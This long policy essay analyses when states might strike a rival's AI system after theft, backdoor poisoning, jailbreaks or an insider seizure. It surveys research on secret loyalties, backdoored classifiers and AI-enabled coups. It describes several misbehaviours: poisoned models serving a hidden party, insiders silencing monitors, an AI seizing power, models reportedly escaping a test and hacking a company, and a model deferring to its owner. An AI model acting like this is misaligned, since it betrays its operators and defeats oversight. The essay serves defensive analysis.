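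A backdoor gives its maker less control than a stolen login would, because the attacker has to decide in advance what the model will do and then get the trigger in front of it. But a backdoor can last much longer. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a case in 2028 in which Chinese intelligence poisons an American coding agent and the developer takes nine months to notice. By then, banks and defence contractors are running a lot of flawed software, and somebody has to find and rewrite it even after the developer withdraws the agent. Going back to an earlier version of the model helps only if the developer knows which version is clean. Comparing the running model with the approved one would reveal a swap, but not poisoning that happened before approval. A subverted model's loyalty could also pass to its successors if the developer trains them on text it wrote.

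An outside government would rarely discover any of this by itself. Banerjee and Aarne think that testing a model through its answers is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Examining the holder's copy of the weights works better, but the government doesn't have access to it. The government would more likely learn of the tampering from a spy inside the service that did it. It would then do best to tell the holder, who is also a victim. It might hesitate for fear of exposing the spy, and the holder might suspect a trick to make it withdraw its best model. Still, a warning does far less harm than an attack, and the government can stop using the model in the meantime.

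### Whether a jailbreak could justify a strike

After the June dispute, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks by how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they need, and how easily others can find them. A foreign government would also want to know whether the holder is able and willing to stop the misuse. According to Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak in Amazon's report gave users no more capability than other models already did.

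Probably every model has some jailbreak, so a government that treated any jailbreak as grounds for attack would have grounds to attack every developer, including those in its own country. A universal jailbreak of a system far more capable than anything else on sale would be a serious danger, but the holder could remove it by suspending public access, as Anthropic did in an evening. Bombing the holder's datacenters might also end the danger but would risk a war.

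One objection to relying on the holder's remedies is that some harm is too quick or too lasting for them. If a jailbroken model has told a terrorist group how to make a pathogen, neither closing the group's account nor launching a strike would take the knowledge back. A strike could help only if it came before the group had asked, when the danger is that somebody might find a jailbreak some day. That danger is an objection to selling the model at all, and a government can raise it with the holder before the release.

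The case is harder when the holder will not act. Suppose hijackers are using the system to shut down a country's hospitals, and neither the developer nor its government responds to warnings. Ten days, the time Anthropic took to deal with GTG-1002, would be a very long wait. The country could first block traffic from the holder's service and go after the hijackers' own machines. If that failed, a brief cyber operation to take the service offline might be defensible. By then, the country's grounds would include the holder's decision to let the attack continue, not just the jailbreak. It is hard to construct a case in which a jailbreak alone would justify destroying a datacenter.

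## Seizure by insiders, factions or a new government

People who work for the holder, or who govern the country it operates in, can capture an AI system without breaking in. They may already have the passwords, the authority to give orders, or soldiers who can surround the building. Unlike a thief, they would also get the holder's datacenters and perhaps its staff. The staff who would normally close a hijacker's account may then be taking orders from the hijackers.

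### Who could take control

A company's leaders could keep the strongest model for themselves and tell engineers to remove its safeguards. A few engineers could copy the weights or alter the training, though they would have to hide this from their colleagues. A security service might not need the company's help to take control of a model. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, leading AI models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks, and whoever runs those networks may be able to take over the models there. A mutinous army unit could occupy a datacenter, but it would need staff with working credentials, who might refuse to help or might destroy the encryption keys.

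A government that takes power irregularly can probably seize an AI system most easily, since company staff may feel bound to obey it. In June 2026 Anthropic took Fable and Mythos offline within five hours of a government order. Employees ordered by a junta to hand over a model might doubt that the order was lawful, but they could have just as little time to decide.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), explain how control of an AI system could lead to control of a country. A coup normally needs many people. Soldiers and officials have to carry out the plotters' orders or at least stand aside, and some coups fail because they refuse. AI that can do these people's jobs would remove that obstacle, and the paper describes three ways in which a small group could exploit this:

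- *Open loyalty*: a head of state or military leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- *Secret loyalty*: the leaders of an AI project build systems that covertly serve them. Military robots might pass every security test, for example, and then carry out a coup once the army has deployed them.
- *Exclusive access*: a few senior people keep for themselves an AI system with superhuman skill at hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design, and use it to gain power until they can stage a coup.

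All of this assumes AI well beyond what any army has deployed, but leading developers have already handed much of their own work to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them. The paper is about the risk from AI agents with their own goals, not from human plotters, but its figures suggest that someone who could direct the agents and silence the monitors would need few human accomplices. People still set the general direction of research and make the most important decisions, so for now a plotter would have to be one of those people or get past them.

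To make such coups harder, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers share their most advanced systems with several independent bodies, so that no one group has a monopoly. This creates a problem for an observer who also fears theft, because each new body with access is another place to steal from.

A person who uses AI to seize power may lose control of the AI. One commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust their AI to take over the country and could not easily use people to keep it in check, so a misaligned AI could very easily seize power for itself. If so, a usurper who sincerely promised to leave other countries alone might be unable to keep that promise.

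### Secret loyalties

A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it advance a particular party's interests without telling its operators, users or auditors. Outsiders might plant one by poisoning the training data. Forethought, the institute where Davidson works, warns in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) that these outsiders could then use the model to seize power. Insiders could plant a secret loyalty more easily because they can choose the training data.

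*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies these loyalties by how often they are active and how freely the model chooses what to do. Basic backdoors are at the narrow end. At the broad end, the model looks for chances to help its master in every conversation and decides for itself how to take them. Nobody can script a coup in advance, so a model that helped to run one would probably have to be near the broad end.

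In published work, researchers have so far built only the narrow kind of loyalty. Lamerton and Roger trained versions of Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, to favour a particular party under specific conditions. Auditors with realistic access, who could only question the models, could not tell them from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what form it took. It is not known whether current methods can create a broad loyalty.

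Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is sometimes given as a real example. In July 2025, users found that it looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's information about who had made it. The episode is weak evidence that anyone is building secret loyalties into models, but it shows that a widely used model can be biased towards its owner before the public notices.

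*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* is more hopeful about detection. A secretly loyal model has to favour someone in particular, so testers can list the likely beneficiaries and check whether the model treats any of them unusually well. For example, they could compare its advice about its developer's chief executive with its advice about the head of a similar company. But insiders may also control the tests and monitors. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to put a backdoor into a safety classifier, and the classifier's performance fell so little that testers could miss the backdoor.

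Whether testing finds a secret loyalty also depends on who does the testing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that the US executive branch has every reason to look for models that favour a company or a foreign power, but no such reason to look for models that favour the executive itself. A foreign government has that reason but usually lacks access to the model. It may therefore go on accepting a rival's system that already serves someone else, because nothing visible happened when the system's loyalty changed.

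### Who counts as the rightful holder

Control of an AI system can change without the system being compromised, as when voters replace a government, shareholders sell a company or a legislature nationalises an industry. A foreign state that treated an unwelcome election result as a seizure of another country's AI systems would in effect be claiming a veto over that country's voters.

Leading AI developers could well change hands lawfully. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump said the federal government might take direct stakes in AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan, reports that in November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested giving the government authority to block the training or release of models. That authority would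 give officials a good deal of control without ownership.

Americans disagree about who the usurper would be. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and thinks it can't be left to oligarchs. Adam Thierer disagrees in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some Americans could therefore see a nationalisation as a rescue and others as a seizure, even if Congress had voted for it.

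A foreign government may object even to a lawful transfer. It may have accepted a company selling a model to banks and hospitals but feel threatened if the army runs it. It then has a reason to stop accepting the holder, which returns the two countries to the ordinary rivalry that MAIM describes. Legality is also a poor guide to danger, because an elected leader who has promised to invade the foreign country could threaten it more than a general who seizes power but has no quarrel with anyone abroad.

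The hardest cases are partly lawful. An elected president might postpone an election under emergency powers, with the courts divided, and use the state's AI systems to stay in office. A company might also gain such power mainly through business. According to Inc. Russia, The Information reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described three possible futures to his staff. In one, a single developer becomes so rich from self-improving AI that it stops supplying computing power to everyone else and, in the extreme case, shuts down other people's computers. Altman reportedly mentioned this only for completeness. Such a developer might break no law until the shutdown.

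After a coup, many governments avoid the question of legitimacy by dealing with whoever is effectively in charge. This has happened with Pakistan, which *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) describes as a country whose nuclear-armed military routinely pushes civilian governments aside. When General Pervez Musharraf seized power there in 1999, foreign governments criticised the coup but continued to deal with Pakistan. This was easier because the army had already been guarding the nuclear weapons, so the coup hardly changed who had them.

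Effective control is harder to establish for an AI system. One faction might hold the capital city and another the datacenter, while the model secretly serves a third. An observing state could check whether the change of control followed existing rules and whether courts or a legislature can still reverse it. But it may learn more about its own safety from whether the new holder keeps the security staff and repeats the old holder's promises.

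### Three crises involving nuclear weapons

In April 1961 four French generals in Algeria rebelled against President Charles de Gaulle, who was moving towards Algerian independence. France had a nuclear device in the Algerian desert, almost ready for a test. According to Cockpit DZ, French technicians took the device by night to the test tower, about fifty kilometres away, and set it off on 25 April as the revolt was failing. They went ahead even though the weather was bad enough to endanger the scientific results. Yves Rocard, a physicist in the French programme, later said they wanted "to rid the site of any atomic bomb" and make it less interesting to the rebels.

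In *A Nuclear Coup* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), Jeffrey Lewis reports the French historian Bruno Tertrais's findings that the plotters seemed uninterested in the device or unaware of its value, and that de Gaulle wanted the explosion partly as a show of authority. Lewis mentions no foreign government that considered intervening. President Kennedy sent de Gaulle a message of support. Other countries had little to fear from a single test device on a tower in the Sahara, and the French detonated it themselves.

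The Soviet crisis of August 1991 was far more dangerous. On 18 August, hardline officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button* reports that at 4:32 that afternoon, generals apparently loyal to the plotters cut off the house's communications, including those of the officers who guarded Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase. The briefcase, which contained codes needed for a launch, stayed disconnected until he had returned to Moscow early on 22 August.

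Outsiders could not tell who was able to launch the weapons. A week later, Time's *Where Was the Black Box?* still left open whether the plotters could have ordered an attack or whether the Soviet deterrent had been paralysed. Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1991) thought the command system had been at risk. The same article named General Mikhail Moiseyev, the army's chief of staff, as a supporter of the coup, but the newspaper corrected this after Gorbachev said Moiseyev was not. A second Los Angeles Times (1991) story reported that Western sources could not reliably locate the smaller, tactical weapons. It also quoted a State Department spokesman, interviewed before the coup, who was "a lot less worried" than a year earlier because of Soviet controls.

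Some of the reassuring facts were not public at the time. The blog Vukutu quotes a 2011 review by R. W. Johnson, who writes that General Maksimov, the commander of the Soviet strategic rocket forces, agreed with the heads of the navy and air force to disobey any launch order from the plotters. If this is right, the commanders had already dealt with the worst danger while the West was worrying about the nuclear briefcase.

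The United States backed Gorbachev, the incumbent, and the survival of the Soviet Union throughout 1991, partly for fear of what one official called "Yugoslavia with nuclear weapons" (National Security Archive, 2016). After the coup, Senator Sam Nunn questioned Gorbachev in Moscow on 2 September but was not reassured (National Security Archive, 2021). Washington then dealt with both Gorbachev and his rising rival, Boris Yeltsin, and later paid to help Russia secure its weapons.

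In June 2023 the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force, mutinied and marched on Moscow. The Moscow Times' *Wagner Neared Russian Nuclear Base During Rebellion* (2023) reports that Reuters tracked 75 vehicles that left the main convoy and came within about 110 kilometres of Voronezh-45, a nuclear weapons store. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Ukraine's military intelligence, said the fighters reached the base. *Wagner fighters neared Russian nuclear base during revolt* reports his claim that they wanted small Soviet-era nuclear devices to "raise the stakes".

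He offered no evidence, and Ukraine, which was at war with Russia, had an interest in making Russia's weapons look insecure. A resident of Talovaya, the town where Reuters lost the fighters' trail, said they stayed there until they turned back. The Kyiv Post reported that the White House thought it unlikely the fighters had entered the base. Western officials repeatedly said the stockpile was never in danger, and President Biden said the United States and its allies had nothing to do with the mutiny.

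None of these accounts describes an outside government that considered a strike, so any explanation of why nobody struck is an inference. In 1991 and 2023, an attack could have started a nuclear war. It might also have killed the guards keeping the weapons from the rebels, and in 1991 it would have missed many of the smaller weapons. All three revolts collapsed within days, which left little time to plan an attack. Restraint looks wise partly because the plotters lost, and nobody can say what the United States would have done if they had held Moscow for a year.

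### The observer's choices in a crisis

An outside power that sees someone trying to capture a rival's AI system can wait, seek assurances, support the people who previously controlled the system, disable the system at their request, or strike without their consent. It would have to choose without knowing who controls the system or who will win.

Waiting does little harm if the revolt fails before the rebels can use the system. Even if they win, they become a government with cities and an economy to lose, so other states may be able to deter them. Rebels who are losing could be more dangerous because they may flee with a copy of the weights or sell it, so an observer that waits for the outcome should also watch the losing side.

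Assurances are useful only if they come from someone who controls the system. During the August 1991 coup, Gorbachev could promise very little because his telephone lines had been cut. In a struggle over an AI system, a message from the datacenter's chief engineer might be more useful than one from the presidential palace, if the observer already knows the engineer and can check that nobody is forcing the message. The observer can talk to both sides without deciding which is legitimate, though the incumbents may resent it.

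Supporting the incumbents makes sense when outsiders can identify them and they have a fair chance of winning. The support could be as small as a public statement or a warning about the plotters' movements. But the incumbents may lose power anyway, as Gorbachev did within four months of the coup. Foreign support could also help an incumbent who is himself seizing power, such as a president using AI to avoid an election or a chief executive who has made the model secretly loyal to himself.

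If rebels have taken the datacenter, the incumbents might ask for outside help to disable the system. They could supply passwords or plans that might allow a remote shutdown instead of a bombing. France's 1961 nuclear test shows that a government in trouble may be willing to destroy something valuable to keep it from rebels. However, both sides may claim to speak for the holder, and an invitation has legal force only if it comes from someone entitled to give it. The rebels could pose as the government to get their opponents' system destroyed. The holder and the observer could reduce this danger by agreeing beforehand on who may make such a request and how to confirm it. The incumbents may still not ask, because they might need the system to defeat the revolt.

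The main problem with a strike without consent is that the observer may not know who controls the system or whether it has been copied. If the incumbents still control it, the observer will have attacked the people it accepted, perhaps when they most needed the system. If the staff have locked everyone out, the strike gains nothing. If the rebels control the system and have already copied it, the strike may destroy most of their computing power but leave them with the model. The case for a strike is strongest when the rebels have the system, intend to use it against the observer and have not yet copied it, but an outsider is unlikely to learn all of this in time.

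### Whether restraint carries over to AI

The most obvious difference from the nuclear cases is speed. Insiders could copy a model's weights within hours, since people with enough authority could lift any limits on outgoing traffic or carry the weights out on disks. Waiting is therefore riskier than it was in 1991. Even a strike on the second day might come too late, so an observer would be tempted to act on the first rumour of a coup.

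Plotters also have more use for AI than for a bomb. A nuclear device does little to help them capture a television station or win over an undecided regiment, which may be one reason the generals in Algiers ignored theirs. An AI system that could intercept messages, plan operations and write propaganda would be useful from the first hour, so plotters would probably try to take it at the start. Having it might make them more likely to succeed.

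The human refusals that helped in 1991 may also be missing. Maksimov and his colleagues could agree to disobey the plotters because a launch needed their cooperation. Few people could block the use of a datacenter full of AI agents in the same way. Developers could restore part of this check by training models to refuse to help with a coup, but insiders who control the training could remove those refusals.

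A large datacenter is also much easier to find than a tactical warhead. Destroying it would deprive the rebels of computing power they could not quickly replace, even if they kept the weights. A strike on an AI system could therefore accomplish more than a strike on a scattered Soviet arsenal, which makes restraint less certain.

The danger of retaliation applies most directly to the AI case. The United States and China, which are the most likely to have the most powerful systems, both have nuclear weapons. If the observer bombed a datacenter in either country during a coup, it would be attacking a nuclear power without knowing who could order the response.

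## Judging a rival's security from outside

A government with only hours to react to a coup or a theft will act largely on what it already believes about the rival's security. It can form that belief years in advance, but nearly all of its evidence will be indirect.

### The five security levels

RAND's scale for the security of model weights runs from security level 1 (SL1) to SL5. RAND defines the attacker at each level by roughly what that attacker can put into a single operation:

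| Level | Attacker it should stop | What the attacker can put into one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who look for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) |
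| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups, in standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, and help from the state |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, and help from the state |

Higher security levels (SLs) require much more expensive measures. At SL2, a developer keeps the weights on servers and off laptops. At SL3, it also lets fewer people access the weights, and only through software that resists copying. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At SL5, the developer keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

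Reaching a security level makes a successful attack on a developer less likely but doesn't rule it out. An SL4 system can "likely" stop most standard operations by a leading state, but RAND thinks the top states can each run more than 100 of these a year. If each attempt on a developer had an independent 3 per cent chance of success (an invented figure), there would be a 46 per cent chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeded.

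Experts also disagree about what the upper levels require. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others said that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Even an observer with a full list of the holder's defences could therefore be unsure how well they would work.

The scale covers only the theft of weights. RAND left out misuse of the public service, so a developer at SL5 could still sell a model that customers can jailbreak. Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers also assumes a foreign thief working in secret, which makes the scale a poor guide to the risk of seizure by the developer's own government.

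### Where the developers stand

No leading developer publishes a tested security level, so the public estimates are informed guesses. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a task force on SL5, guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were much lower.

About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting unreleased models, put the leading companies at broadly SL3. It notes that Anthropic has adopted at least one SL4 measure, which lets only approved programs run. Anthropic also limits outgoing traffic, but it does this through its network, while SL4 requires hardware limits. Unnamed sources in the Financial Times gave much the same estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic. Their agreement with the essay is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because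 AI security is a small field and both may draw on the same impressions.

If the guesses are right, an observer can be fairly calm about the threat to the best American developers from a criminal gang or a sect, but not from a hostile intelligence service.

No comparable estimate for a Chinese developer seems to be public. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026) explains that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights. Observers have predicted since early 2025 that Beijing would end this practice, but laboratories were still releasing weights in August 2026, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* (Webster 2026). A Chinese laboratory's security therefore matters mainly for models it has not released.

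In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, because they have close ties to the government and the state faces few restrictions on surveillance. This would help against foreign spies but would not stop a faction inside the Chinese state, which could use the same powers to take a model.

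### Algorithmic secrets

A third party can also gain a dangerous system by learning how to build one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months.

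The new scale runs from insight security level 1 (ISL1) to ISL5 and uses the same five grades of attacker. The defences differ because stealing weights requires moving terabytes, while a secret such as a training method may fit into a few sentences, and a thief might only need to overhear a researcher at a party. Of the 44 attack routes in the study, six are new to the scale, including reading over someone's shoulder and drawing secrets out of people in conversation. The 20 experts RAND consulted worried most about human spies and careless talk.

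The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2 this is an informal habit of telling only the teams that need to know. ISL3 makes the divisions formal, ISL4 enforces them with encryption, and at ISL5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. ISL5 also includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters, which few AI researchers would accept.

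A developer may be at different levels on the two scales. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 on its weights but only ISL2 on its methods. An observer that looked only at how well the company guards its weights would underestimate what a rival state could learn. The observer could worry less about a terrorist group, which would have neither the computing power nor the engineers to use a stolen training method, though the group might sell the method to someone who has both.

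### What an outsider can see

Published policies are the easiest evidence to get. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, none of them from mainland China, and finds that they commonly include security for model weights. But a policy describes what a company intends to do, often only once its models become more dangerous. A policy may also lack details because the company has no plan or because it doesn't want to help attackers, and an outsider can't tell which.

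Policies may also give little detail about the models an observer should fear most. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that developers keep some versions without safeguards for use in testing and others, deliberately trained to misbehave, for use in research. OpenAI's policy does require extra protection during development for models with the most dangerous capabilities, but according to the essay, the details are vague or missing.

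Judging developers by their disclosed breaches favors those that miss or conceal intrusions, even though such breaches seem to be stronger evidence than promises. Suppose one developer suffers four intrusions, finds three and announces them, while another suffers ten and finds none. The second would look safer on the public record, despite having been broken into more often. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats a run of lapses at Anthropic in spring 2026 as a sign of poor basic security. That may be right, but the comparison with other companies is fair only if their lapses were equally likely to become public.

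The same applies to attempts to copy a model's abilities through its answers. Just Security, an American website on security law, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all disclosed such attempts, which in Anthropic's case involved more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A developer that never looked for fraudulent accounts would have nothing to disclose. State attacks are the least visible. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

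A successful intrusion shows weakness only against attackers at least as skilled as the intruder. A developer fails even SL1 if a hobbyist reaches the weights over a weekend, but may still be at SL4 if it takes a thousand state specialists three years, because SL4 is not meant to stop them. It also matters which part of the system the intruder reached. The outsiders who got into Mythos Preview exposed weak control over who could use the model, but there was no sign that they got near the weights.

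An observer can easily misread its own success in breaking into a developer's systems. A leading intelligence agency that gets in learns that an agency with its capabilities can do so, but it learns little about whether a criminal gang could. The operation may even have seemed cheap because the agency had already paid for its tools and the unknown software flaws it used.

An outside observer can learn a surprising amount about a company's security from where its staff work, how freely they travel and what they let slip at conferences. Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which by itself rules out SL2. ISL4 calls for strict rules on foreign travel, exit searches and remote work only from approved places, so a company whose researchers write code in cafés is almost certainly below it. But it might still guard its weights well, and watching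 its staff won't show whether it has hardware that limits outgoing data.

Foreign staff can also look more dangerous than they are. Thiergart notes that American developers depend on foreign engineers whom they cannot replace, and considers these engineers an asset. An observer that judged staff only by nationality would rate the most talented laboratories as the least secure, and might miss a disloyal employee whose nationality raised no suspicion.

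An outside audit can look behind the published policy, but the observer has to trust the auditor. RAND has set out several possible systems, including government-enforced standards for high-risk developers and an industry consortium that certifies its members. A rival government may trust neither the holder's officials nor the holder's industry. An audit also describes the company on the day of the visit, and it can only be as good as the attackers it imitates. RAND expects testers at SL4 to have experience of dealing with intelligence agencies, which an ordinary commercial auditor may lack. (A holder could offer its rivals more direct proof, which is a separate subject.)

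Espionage can uncover what the other sources miss, such as an internal report on an intrusion that the company has kept quiet. But spies see only the parts of a company they can get into, which are probably the least secure parts, so their reports will tend to make the company look less secure than it is. Arnold warns of a fine line between watching a rival's progress and stealing its secrets. Spying is also provocative, because a holder that finds a foreign agency inside its network has no reason to believe that the agency was only assessing its security. The agency may also leave behind a vulnerability that a thief can use.

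### Learning that a theft is under way

An observer might learn of a theft in progress from the holder, from a spy in the thief's own service, or from its own access to the holder's network. All of these sources can be wrong, partly because innocent events can look like theft. For example, a developer that moves its model to a new datacenter copies the weights on purpose. At SL4, RAND wants developers to test their security by trying to steal their own weights, and a spy who saw only part of such a drill could easily report it as a real theft.

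Deception meant for thieves can also fool observers. SL3 includes decoy systems that attract intruders, and ISL4 includes planting false information to trace leaks. A spy inside the thief's intelligence service might accurately report that his colleagues believe they have stolen a model, when they only have a decoy.

Even a correct report of an intrusion may name the wrong culprit. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*, Hugging Face did not know who was behind the July 2026 break-in until about a week after discovering it, when OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. A foreign government watching the same break-in would have had far less evidence than Hugging Face and might reasonably have suspected a hostile state.

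Suppose, purely for illustration, that a theft is under way in 2 per cent of periods (weeks, say). The observer's warning system catches 80 per cent of thefts and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet periods. Out of 1,000 periods:

- 20 contain a theft, and the system catches 16 of them.
- 980 are quiet, and the system sounds in 49 of them.

The observer therefore gets 65 warnings, of which 16, or about 25 per cent, point to real thefts. The warning system is right in most periods, but quiet periods are so much more common than thefts that even a small error rate among them produces most of the warnings.

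The share of warnings that are real depends heavily on how rare thefts are. If a theft were under way in only 0.2 per cent of periods, about 3 per cent of warnings would be real. Nobody knows how often thefts happen at a leading developer, and the observer will estimate this from the same unreliable evidence about the holder's security. An observer that thinks a rival is careless will believe more of the warnings about it.

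The observer can reduce false alarms by making its warning system less sensitive, but it will then miss more thefts. A second source is a better remedy. If another system with the same error rates also reports a theft, and its errors are independent of the first's, the chance that the theft is real rises from 25 to about 84 per cent. In practice, two agencies often turn out to rely on the same informant, so their errors are not independent. The thief may also finish while the observer waits for the second source.

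### Staged compromises

These figures assume that nobody is trying to set off the alarm. Cold War strategists, including Herman Kahn, worried about *catalytic war*, in which a third power starts a war between two others. In the classic scenario, a smaller country secretly fires a nuclear missile at one superpower, which blames the other and retaliates. The plan was never very attractive, because it required a nuclear weapon and the country behind it could expect destruction if either superpower found out.

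An observer's fear of theft would give a third party an easier way to provoke an attack on the holder, by making it look as if the system had been stolen. The third party could forge messages boasting of a successful theft, feed a false story to one of the observer's informants, or break into the holder's network clumsily enough for the observer to notice. A competitor of the holder might do this to get the holder's best system destroyed, and a hostile state might do it to start a fight between the two countries. Neither would need to steal the weights, so good security at the holder would not prevent this. No case of this kind is known, and the danger is inferred from the older theory.

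A provocateur in the nuclear scenario has to make the victim blame the wrong country, but that is unnecessary here because the observer would strike the holder to keep the system from the thief, even while believing the holder innocent. A truthful assurance from the holder that it meant no harm would not remove the reason for the attack. The holder would have to show that no theft is happening, and it may not be sure of this itself.

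Deliberate provocation also makes estimates of error unreliable. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent in ordinary times does not predict how often the alarm will sound when someone is trying to trigger it. Two sources that normally err independently may err together, because the provocateur can deceive both. The more openly an observer announces that it will strike a compromised system, the more a provocateur stands to gain from faking a compromise.

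An observer can partly guard against faked evidence of a theft by asking who would benefit from a strike and by showing the evidence to the system's holder, which can check its own logs. Suspicion is also risky, because dismissing a real warning as a provocation would help the thief.

### The observability critique

Arnold objects more broadly to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). He doubts that states can see how close their rivals are to superintelligence, which they must do to deter each other's bids for it. Chips and datacenters are fairly visible, but better algorithms are harder to see and may matter as much. This is partly why the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress may also come in sudden bursts, across a dozen or more laboratories, and the spying needed to follow it may cause a crisis.

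Arnold fears that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and sabotage the service, or might miss a real breakthrough. Each side may also expect the other to attack on the basis of poor evidence, and so decide to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they argue that any race to superintelligence has this problem, whether or not states adopt MAIM, and that MAIM's proposals for talks, transparency and verification would help. A related objection is that AI systems designing their own successors might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, which leaves time to notice and respond.

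They are right that abandoning MAIM would not make anyone's AI programme easier to see. But Arnold's point still holds until the verification exists, because governments would have to decide whether to sabotage a programme based on the poor evidence they have now.

Outside monitoring is much less useful for detecting theft than for detecting a race to superintelligence. A race needs enormous datacenters and probably takes months, while a thief may copy the weights within hours or days without leaving anything visible to satellites. Inspectors who count chips would not detect the theft either.

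Better security also makes an AI project harder to judge from outside. The same lax security that leaves AI projects open to sabotage helps states spy on them. An observer that fears theft wants the holder to fix its security. If the holder does, the observer's spies will find it harder to get in too, and the observer may go on judging the holder by weaknesses that no longer exist.

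## When the risk of compromise makes a strike look worthwhile

An observer with even a rough estimate of a rival's security has to decide how much risk to accept. That depends on what the observer would lose by striking and how much of the danger a strike would remove. Political scientists have long studied a similar decision, in which a declining state considers attacking a rising one before the balance of power turns against it.

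### Why states fight over a future balance

In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and some settlement would leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that a state that expects to grow stronger cannot commit itself to today's bargain. Robert Powell developed this answer in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006). *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals who fear its AI, cites Powell for the point that a shift in power can lead to war even when neither side is mistaken about the other.

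In a simple example, two states will divide something worth 100 next year, and a war would cost each of them 10. Today each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so the first state can expect 40 from fighting now. By next year its chance will have dropped to 20 per cent. The second state could then expect 70 from a war, so it would offer the first state no more than 30. Today it would willingly promise 45, which would leave both better off than war. But next year it would have no reason to hand over the extra 15, so the first state attacks now.

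A holder that the observer trusts would keep its promises, but power may pass to a third party that promised nothing. The observer and the holder can still bargain, since almost any holder would rather spend heavily on security than suffer an attack. However, the holder may spend the money and lose the system anyway, and neither side can make a deal with a thief they haven't identified.

Fearon and Powell's theory fits a hostile state that steals a model better than it fits a sect that wants to release a pathogen. The theory explains wars over who will be strong enough to make demands, and a hostile state might use a stolen model to gain that strength. The sect has no demands, so an observer that fears it is in much the same position as a householder deciding how much to spend to avoid a fire.

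Patell and Guest come closest to addressing compromise with what they call the type shift problem. In their model, the United States signals that it will not use overwhelming AI power to destroy a rival, and the rival then chooses whether to attack. The signal may be sincere, but American leaders could be replaced, or power could change their intentions, before the United States has that advantage. If *p* is the chance of such a change, *V* the rival's loss if the United States turns on it, and *c* the rival's loss from fighting, then the expected loss from waiting is *p·V*. The rival does better by attacking when *p* is greater than *c/V*. A compromise affects an observing state similarly, because the intentions behind the system change while the system stays the same.

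### The threshold

Patell and Guest's formula assumes that fighting removes the danger completely and that a state which turns aggressive will certainly do the harm. Neither is safe to assume about a stolen AI system, so adapting the formula takes two more quantities:

- *p* is the chance that a third party compromises the system during the period the observer cares about.
- *q* is the chance that the third party can then use the system to do the observer serious harm.
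- *L* is the loss from that harm.
- *e* is the share of the risk that a strike removes.
- *K* is the cost of the strike to the observer, including retaliation, lost trade and damaged relations.

If the observer waits, its expected loss is *p·q·L*. If it strikes, it pays *K* and still faces the part of the risk that the strike did not remove, which is (1 − *e*)·*p·q·L*. Striking is therefore better when

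*p* > *K* / (*e·q·L*).

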